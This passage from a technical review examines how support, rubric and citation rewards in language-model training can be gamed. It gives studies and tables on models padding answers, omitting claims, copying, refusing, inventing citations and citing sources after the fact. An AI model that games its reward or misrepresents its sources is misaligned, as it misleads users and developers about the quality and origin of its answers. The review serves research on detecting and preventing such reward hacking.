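People also differ over how strict to be. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims but with another on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whose labels are used for comparison.

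### Long documents and scattered evidence

Scorers tend to do worse on longer sources. One of the commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% for documents under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole difference. On the full-length news articles, the model detected only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The combined system detected 33, partly because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time.

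A claim that draws on several passages is even harder to judge if the scorer can't read them together. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running the same MiniCheck model on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 tokens, keeping the highest score from any chunk. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single chunk. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Consistently fewer than 5% changed in the opposite direction. Like SummaC's maximum over source sentences, a chunked score therefore discourages a policy from combining facts from distant parts of a document.

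Many pipelines pass only a few retrieved sentences to the scorer. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) varied how much text the scorer received around each retrieved sentence. For summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, adding two sentences on either side raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. SummaC-Conv's average barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.34. The summaries stayed the same, so a retrieval setting alone can change the reward considerably.

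Mujahid and colleagues also repeated most of Ramprasad and Wallace's harmless edits on long documents. MiniCheck was among the most stable scorers, but it had trouble with negations that didn't change the meaning, especially in legal texts.

They also found that claims resembling many parts of the source scored lower in law and fiction, but often higher when the source was a set of scientific papers. These claims are usually broad and compress a lot of material. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the scorers were wrong or the broad claims were less well supported. If the scorers were wrong, training on their scores would lead a legal summariser to favour details that a single sentence can confirm over a judgment's overall reasoning.

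## Raising the score by saying less or adding easy claims

Even an accurate scorer can reward a worse answer, because the reward is usually an average over claims. A policy can raise that average by correcting unsupported claims, but also by deleting them, making them vaguer, or adding other claims that are easy to support.

### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose an answer makes five claims and its sources support three of them. The table shows how a scorer that makes no mistakes would grade some possible revisions.

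| Revision | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Correct one unsupported claim | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Add five trivial claims | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Delete both unsupported claims | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Make both unsupported claims vague enough to be supported | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Replace the answer with one copied sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Refuse to answer | 0 of 0 | depends on the scorer |

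Adding five trivial claims raises the score as much as correcting one of the two errors, although the padded answer still contains both. Each additional trivial claim raises the score less, and reaching 0.95 would take 35 in total. Deleting the two errors would raise the score above 0.95 with far fewer changes.

If S of an answer's T claims have support, adding a claim with probability p of support raises the expected score only if p is greater than S/T, and dropping one raises it if p is less than S/T. A policy whose claims are supported 90% of the time can thus raise its expected score by leaving out a claim with an 80% chance of support, even if the reader needs that claim most. As the policy's support rate rises, more claims fall below it and become worth omitting.

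*Core* (2024) found that popular scores of this kind often rate obvious or repetitive text highly, and proposed counting only informative, distinct claims.

A refusal's score depends on how the scorer treats answers without claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with FAITH, a method whose training data and reward favour very short answers. The model then answered even long-form requests with about one word. On one set of general instructions, its precision (the share of its claims that web searches supported) was 10.1% when answers without claims scored zero and 78.1% when the researchers excluded those answers.

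### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to block several of these moves at once. In this work, first released in August 2025, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers to factual questions from memory. Their scorer splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. It therefore estimates factuality and not support from a supplied source, but the arithmetic is the same. The reward is

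R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya and colleagues point out that this change also rewards making more claims. One supported claim earns 0.5 and nine earn 0.9, though precision is perfect in both cases. This discourages one-line answers, but it also slightly increases the reward for padding.

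The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, with 50% meaning no preference.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
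| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points and increased the number of supported claims, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's facts being less relevant. Adding a small reward for detail gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate in the table. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

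The relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4%, while precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's and the answers contained 23% more supported claims. With λ = 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than before training, but the win rate fell to 45.7% and unsupported claims rose from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer. At this setting, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, compared with 0.007 at λ = 0.01, and that is not much less than the 0.1 for winning the comparison.

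Omission appeared at an earlier stage of the same project. To prepare the model for reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

No human raters checked these results, although the evaluation used different judges from those used in training. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, precision rose by only 1.1 and 2.8 points on two benchmarks, and the number of supported claims fell on both. They used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small add-on to the model, so this is weak evidence against the full method.

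They also found claims that were supported but irrelevant in 36% of their trained model's biographies, and answers with more of these claims earned higher rewards. However, the figure ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods that produced long answers, so this reward probably didn't cause the padding. The true figures may be lower, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic judgements that a claim was irrelevant.

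### Copying, coverage and density

A model can raise its faithfulness score by copying more, as Qwen3.5-9B did in training. *FEQA* (2020) found that summarisers made more factual errors as their sentences departed further from the article's wording.

*Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, introduced two measures of copying. A program finds the fragments of text that a summary shares with its article. If the summary has n words and the fragments have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then

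coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) ÷ n

density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) ÷ n

A ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. A copied sentence and a new one built entirely from the article's vocabulary both have a coverage of 1, but their densities can differ widely. A ten-word sentence has a density of 10 if the model copied it whole and 1 if every fragment is a single word.

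In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) used coverage to test whether methods for improving faithfulness did anything besides increase copying. They sorted training summaries into four groups by coverage and trained a separate summariser on each. These four control models had no special training for faithfulness, so they show how faithful a summariser becomes just by learning from examples that copy more. Annotators judged each model's output for 200 articles. The table shows results for Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines. The last column is a straight-line estimate from the four control models.

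| Model | Coverage (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Expected at that coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 | – |
| Control, less copying | 60.6 | 79.5 | – |
| Control, more copying | 73.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Control, most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 | – |
| Ordinary training | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

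Loss Truncation removes training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and DAE trains only on words that a checker labels factual. Both scored three or four points higher than ordinary training, but no higher than the estimate for a control model with the same coverage. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying.

The Gigaword figures don't quite show that. The ordinary model was already almost four points below the line. Moving along the line from the ordinary model's coverage to Loss Truncation's would add less than one point, but faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. The figures do show that training on examples with more copying would have worked about as well as either method.

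Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes the four control models' summaries of an article and picks the one that copies least among those a classifier accepts as faithful. The selected summaries copied much less than the ordinary model's and were slightly more faithful, so faithfulness can improve without more copying.

Copying also explains little of the 2023 summariser's improvement. In the lightly regularised model, the share of words taken from the article rose by about six points. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword line, that increase would correspond to less than five points of faithfulness, while human-rated support rose by 29 points. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

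Results are more mixed for newer models that answer from retrieved passages. Pham and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that were supported, with a KL penalty. Averaged over five question sets, the error rate among sentences the model wrote itself, rather than copied, fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. But it also wrote fewer supported sentences of its own, 2.03 per answer instead of 2.17, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving out risky sentences. Pham and colleagues accept that copying is fine where users want verbatim quotations.

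### How penalties move the problem

Pham and colleagues also measured what happened when they tried to stop the copying. They call a sentence vacuous if the scorer accepts it when the only source is the question itself. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one question set.

| Training reward | Supported sentences (%) | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
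|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Support only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Support with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Support with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused almost two-thirds of the questions. These refusals must have scored well, because the overall score was 92.0%. Even if every other answer had perfect support, the refusals would have had to average about 88%.

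Balancing the training data didn't stop the copying either. In another experiment, Pham and colleagues trained the model to prefer the better-supported of two answers with about the same amount of copied text. Copied text still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

When researchers removed the test for vacuous sentences from their own per-sentence reward, the share of such sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. On a set of expert questions, the error rate among the model's own sentences rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

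Rewards that give explicit credit for refusals can also make them too common. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with rewards for format and factuality. If an answer has probability p of being correct, it scores 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher when p is below two-thirds. In the reproduction, every run that used the published code's learning rate or skipped the initial imitation stage collapsed into refusals.

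### Rewards that count only coverage

Rubric rewards usually have the opposite weakness. Like recall, they give credit for the points an answer includes, and they often penalize unnecessary or false material only lightly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and only 8.6% to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with a strong judge applying the rubrics. Three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

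Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the imbalance in the rubrics was responsible but had only correlational evidence. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested this more directly by adding a precision term. Its reward, FORK, treats rubric coverage as recall and checks each sentence in the answer.

A judge model first matches sentences to rubric criteria. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the matching sentences share equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. The judge also decides whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with recall R:

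reward = (1 + β²) · P · R ÷ (β² · P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. Suppose β = 1 and five of an answer's ten sentences are necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.5. If its recall is 0.6, its reward is 0.55. Adding ten useless sentences halves the precision and lowers the reward to 0.35. Cutting the original answer to one good sentence with a recall of 0.15 lowers the reward to 0.26.

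On medical questions, the results were as follows. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-5.4 judging without a rubric.

| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length (original = 1) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
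| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 68.0 |

The judge's two general criteria were that everything in the answer should be necessary and correct. They barely helped, probably because they carried little weight compared with the other criteria. The way FORK combines its terms also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used a plain average of precision and recall, the policy's precision rose slightly but its recall fell to 26.2%.

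FORK also has weaknesses. The judge assesses each sentence's correctness without a source document, so a true but unsupported claim can earn full credit. It judges necessity by the rubric, so a useful warning that isn't in the rubric counts as padding. If a criterion takes several sentences to explain properly, each sentence gets only part of the credit.

Combining precision and recall doesn't by itself prevent repetition. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched human ones. With a recall reward, it wrote far too many critiques. They switched to a score that combined recall with precision, but after longer training the model began repeating identical critiques. If one of two critiques matches and the scorer counts every repeat, writing the matching one nine more times raises precision from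 50% to 91%. Wang and colleagues then told the scorer to check for repetition first. FORK discourages repetition by dividing the credit among the repeats.

### What each added term blocks

Each addition discourages some of these moves and leaves others available.

| Added to a support reward | Discourages | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the number of supported claims | Omission, very short answers | Padding, irrelevant facts, vagueness |
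| Comparison with a reference answer | Irrelevant facts | The judge's biases, and padding if the detail reward is large |
| Copy penalty | Copying | Vacuous sentences, refusals |
| No credit for copied or vacuous sentences | Copying, restating the question | Close paraphrase, answering without evidence |
| Rubric coverage | Omission, refusals | Padding, errors the rubric doesn't mention |
| Rubric coverage with FORK's precision | Omission, padding | Loss of useful points missing from the rubric |

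Vagueness is particularly hard to discourage, because "412 patients" and "several hundred patients" each count as one supported claim. A rubric could ask for the exact number, but the judge would have to enforce it. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge had marked a criterion as met but all three reference judges had rejected it. In 21.1% of these cases, the training judge had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic.

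Some of these terms can work together. In the DR Tulu reward, for example, the rubric discourages the omissions that the citation term would otherwise reward. For answers based on documents, developers could replace FORK's correctness check with a support check against those documents, though Ryu and colleagues didn't test this.

When the documents don't contain the answer, a reward for coverage scores a refusal lower than a guess that matches the rubric. The per-sentence reward that Pham and colleagues propose also gives no credit for refusing. When the passages didn't answer the question, their judge preferred the original model's refusal to the trained model's answer. Training would need to include such questions and reward a refusal only when the evidence is missing.

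## Invented and surplus citations

Citations that add nothing can still make an answer look well supported if whoever scores it doesn't open them. Invented citations name a work that doesn't exist, while surplus citations name a real work that doesn't support the claim. An audit in *The Lancet* found an invented reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Practical Neurology notes that the audit couldn't determine the cause.

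### Whether readers prefer more citations

A reward model trained on human votes will pay for surplus citations if voters like them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from users of a public website who compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the odds that answer A beats answer B:

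log(P(A wins) ÷ P(B wins)) = difference in model strength + Σₖ γₖ · dₖ

where dₖ is the normalised difference between the answers on feature k, such as length, and γₖ is how much that feature matters to voters. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. An answer that is one unit ahead on citations (roughly one standard deviation) would therefore win about 55% of otherwise even contests.

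For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting its claim. Voters favoured supporting and irrelevant citations about equally (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), and contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and they depend on automatic labels. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports something similar for literature reviews. When two answers clearly differed in their number of citations, that number had an almost decisive effect on votes, and answers that cited a few well-chosen works often lost.

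Specialists seem less swayed by extra citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers about the scientific literature and found that the voters preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, controlling for length and content. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. A more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. A second dataset, with only 169 comparisons, showed the same pattern. These results may differ from Search Arena's because voters in both datasets had access to the cited sources, or because they were experts judging a narrower kind of question.

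Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open language models that couldn't open the sources. These judges did not consistently favour answers with more citations. On the SciArena data, one trained as a reward model penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, and two showed no significant effect. Shuffling the web addresses within an answer's reference list lowered preference for that answer by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for two of the four judges. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered it by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Training a policy against such a judge would therefore reward references that look right more than it would reward correct links.

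### What happens when a prompt asks for sources

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training makes models invent citations. Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses and planned analyses before querying any model.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third are about well-known works, and another third are about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. The rest are unanswerable because no correct work exists to cite, so any citation a model offers is wrong.

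Twelve open checkpoints answered every question without access to search. They come from four training stages of three models (Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion). The first checkpoint is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The second follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and the third follows preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. The fourth is the final release, which for Tülu 3 follows a stage of RLVR.

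Each model saw each question with four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, which doesn't mention sources

This produced 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and as clean if it cited nothing.

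Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained models (all those past the base stage) from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, against 76.3% for the final release. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, so the drop doesn't hold for all base models. The rise in post-trained models hardly changed with the added checkpoints.

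Longer answers have more room for citations, so the request for three paragraphs serves as a control. Post-trained models given that request had a fabrication rate of about 45%. Asking for sources raised the rate by a further 28.4 points.

The control matches the demand for length but not the number of citations. Across all models, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 when it asked for length. Because one invented citation is enough to mark an answer as fabricated, citing more raises the fabrication rate even if each citation is no more likely to be invented. If each citation has a 40% chance of being invented, an answer with two has a 64% chance of being marked. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, asking for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced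 that ratio to 2.28, so citing more explains a good part of the effect but not all of it.

Across all checkpoints, the prompt that allowed uncertainty instead cut fabrication from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure questions and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable ones.

### Whether training rewards are to blame

The reward-hacking explanation is that evaluators favour answers that look sourced and don't check the sources, so training teaches models to cite works whether or not they exist. To test whether an evaluator that doesn't check sources would have this effect, Naboulsi built a simple preference model. It uses the number of citations in an answer, how well they follow a standard format, and how plausible the author and venue names look, but not whether the cited works exist. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the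 final release. It chose the final release's answer in 86% of pairs.

When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, with ties counted as half. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards the number of citations and not convincing detail. There is little evidence that it doesn't reward detail, since 856 of the 904 pairs with equal counts were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the remaining 48, the model chose the final release 38 times, so convincing detail may matter when there are citations to compare.

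This test is also somewhat circular. Half of the training answers came from base models and half from final releases, and the preference model seems to have learned from those labels which kind to prefer. If so, the 86% shows that citation count distinguishes the two kinds of answer in a new model family, but not that an independent evaluator would choose the final release. The Search Arena votes are better evidence of that, at least for members of the public.

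Naboulsi's main prediction about training also failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent citations because they are rewarded for it, the habit should grow fastest on obscure questions, where a source exists but the model probably can't recall it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as fast on questions about well-known works, and the small difference was not significant. Naboulsi had planned to test 23 checkpoints, which would have given a 97.5% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, but the twelve actually tested gave only a 73% chance. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83% and the estimated difference was slightly negative.

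This null result counts against the specific prediction more than against the general idea. A reward that counts citations without checking them gives an invented citation the same credit on any kind of question, so it could just as well cause a rise in invented citations across all question types.

The timing of the increase is harder to explain by reward hacking. The table shows the share of answers with an invented citation, across all prompts.

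| Model | Base (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Preference training (%) | Final release (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3 | 34.1 | 49.4 | 48.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4 | 35.6 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0 | 28.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 25 of the 40 points, although it only imitates examples and has no reward to exploit. Preference training adds another 14, which fits reward hacking better, and the last stage adds almost nothing.

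Ordinary instruction-following could explain the effect of the prompts just as well. A model trained to follow instructions, with no way to look anything up, will invent sources when asked for two. It will also cite less when told that uncertainty is acceptable, as these models did. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't separate the two explanations, because it compares finished checkpoints and never varies the reward. A direct test would train copies of one model with rewards that differ only in whether they check that citations exist.

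Naboulsi also tested whether Tülu 3 8B's internal activations differ between real and invented citations. A classifier trained on those activations to separate the two scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained to separate true from false statements in general did no better than chance on citations. The activations therefore contain information about which citations are invented, but Naboulsi doesn't claim that the model knows it is inventing them.

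### Errors in checking the citations

Checking whether citations exist caused most of the trouble in Naboulsi's study. Naboulsi first looked up each citation in databases such as Crossref (a registry of publications and their identifiers), OpenAlex (an index of research papers) and CourtListener (a collection of court opinions). This lookup was right on only 46% of 50 hand-labelled citations. It often couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works that the databases don't cover.

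Naboulsi therefore gave every citation that the lookup hadn't confirmed to a language model with web search. This raised agreement on the same 50 citations to 96%. However, 88% of those citations were real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system scored 71.9%, against 54.6% for always answering "real". It caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged as invented were in fact invented.

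The lookup's approvals were unreliable too. In the harder sample, 8 of the 20 citations it had confirmed were invented. Naboulsi then sent the judge 6,852 confirmed citations from answers that had seemed clean, and the judge rejected 26.8% of them.

| | Before re-judging | After re-judging |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with citations that contain an invented one (%) | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Post-trained models, question alone (%) | 31.7 | 34.2 |
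| Post-trained models, asked for citations (%) | 57.2 | 73.7 |
| Effect specific to asking for citations (points) | 12.6 | 28.4 |

This correction more than doubled the headline effect, and it could only change answers from clean to fabricated. Answers to the request for citations had the most confirmed citations to re-examine, so the judge's false alarms would tend to inflate the effect. The 12.6-point figure is therefore safer to rely on. Still, the hand labels suggest that the lookup had missed many invented citations, so much of the correction is probably real.

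The judge also changed during the study. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as invented and 49.1% of the next 7,500, though the mix of citations was nearly the same. The higher rate persisted, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Tests found no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others. One test found that it affected some prompts more than others, but another found no difference. Naboulsi did all the hand labeling alone. The rise after a request for citations appears under both versions of the analysis, but the percentages are rough.

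The judge was also instructed not to consider whether a citation supported the surrounding claim. A real paper on the wrong subject therefore counted as clean, so these figures don't measure surplus citations.

### Existence checks as rewards

Developers can use the same kind of lookup as a training reward. Part of DR Tulu's reward is for identifiers that match something the agent retrieved. If a model cites from memory, its citations must be checked against an outside database instead.

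Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. If a reference includes a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), the program looks it up in Crossref and compares the title. Otherwise, or if that fails, it searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and authors. The reward for an answer with N references is

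R = (N_valid − 2 · N_invalid) ÷ N − 0.1 · u

where u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references receives −1.

Comparing titles matters because a working DOI may still belong to another paper. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that 21 of 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to invented citations led to real but unrelated articles.

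Goyal trained the model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best checkpoint, then rose to 79.7% with longer training. Since Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the test questions, 76.7% is probably slightly too low. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training had a lower failure rate, 68.5%.

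Goyal set the reward for citing nothing at −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving out references, but at these error rates that reward favors leaving them out. Ignoring the small term for uncited sentences, an answer in which a share v of the references is valid earns 3v − 2, which exceeds −1 only if more than a third are valid. The model's average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It didn't learn to do so, and its average number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7. It probably wrote too few answers without references for training to reinforce them. With a longer run or more varied sampling, it might have learned to leave references out.

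Goyal also checked whether the model was gaming the reward by citing less. Answers with a positive reward averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterwards. The percentages imply that these averages come from just three answers before training and four afterwards, so the drop in answers whose references were all invalid, from 39% to 28%, is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

Training also cut the share of the model's references with a DOI from 54% to 14%, presumably because an invented DOI is easy to catch. The remaining references were more often valid but gave readers less help in finding the work. The title search is also less strict. Under Goyal's formula, a reference with a real paper's exact title and year passes even if every author is wrong. Naboulsi would count it as invented if the names belonged to a different real paper.

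Goyal calls such a check unspoofable, and it accepted none of the 47 invented references in a test. But Naboulsi's lookup, which used some of the same databases, accepted many invented references. The difference may come from the matching rules or the kinds of citation tested, so developers should test a checker on references from their own policy. They should also test how often it rejects real references. Goyal's checker rejected about 7.7% of them, including some conference papers and preprints, and a reward based on it discourages citing such works.

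When a model can search, its search log is a more complete record to check citations against. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write peer reviews and rebuttals, and checks each reference's title and identifier against the papers the agent's searches returned. If any reference fails, the whole attempt receives a penalty of −1. If each citation has a 2% chance of failing, an answer with five citations is penalized about 10% of the time, and one with twenty about 33%. The rule therefore discourages long reference lists, including useful ones, unless the agent copies its references very accurately.

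None of these checks tests whether the cited work supports the claim. In the Germany example, a real article about Berlin's nightlife would pass as a source for the claim that Berlin is the capital. Goyal's model shifted towards less relevant citations when answering a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes. Before training, it cited a study on that subject, but afterwards it cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which are easier to remember and so more likely to pass the check. Developers could avoid rewarding such citations by giving a reward only when the work both exists and supports the claim. The program would then have to retrieve the text of each work, which is often behind a paywall.

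## Citations that support a claim but were not used to make it

A model may write a claim from memory and then find a real work to cite that supports it. This post-rationalization can produce the same text as an answer taken from the passage, as in the Berlin example, so checking only whether the source supports the claim cannot detect it, however accurate the scorer is.

Whether a model used the source it cites may not matter much to a reader who only wants to confirm a claim, but it matters more to one who assumes from the citation that the answer came from the evidence. A model that generates its answer before using the sources can cite one that supports the answer and leave out one that contradicts it, and its answer may stay the same when newer documents replace old ones.

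### Copying words into another passage

Wallat and colleagues derive two testable requirements from their definition of citation faithfulness. If the relevant facts in a cited document change, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement in another way. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Their experiment tests the second requirement.

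The experiment used real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset and Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. The model answered each question from five passages. The researchers then took a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage for the statement in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it.

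Wallat and colleagues summarise this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure is the share of altered passages that were cited, and it seems to cover only the reruns in which the old statement reappeared (63% to 70% of all reruns). It is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The experiment also had no control, so some citations may have moved for reasons unrelated to the added words.

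Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Their version, the planting probe, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite. The passage it did cite stays in place.
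3. The model answers again with the same prompt.
4. The program finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight". It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that didn't mention Ledger or the film. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still there.

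### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan measure how much of the citation rate the planted words cause:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words added) − P(model cites the passage | no words added)

The control rate is always 0 for a retrieved passage that the claim didn't cite. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always chooses the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for the claim.

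If the program plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence, and then counts a citation of that passage anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the unedited answer always cites that passage. The table shows the untrained base model's results on Natural Questions.

| Passage that receives the words | Citations counted | With planted words (%) | Control (%) |
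|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | On the matching sentence | 14.0 | 0 |
| Swapped in from another question | On the matching sentence | 10.8 | 0 |
| Cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 84.1 | 100 |
| Cited for another sentence | On the matching sentence | 13.0 | 0 |

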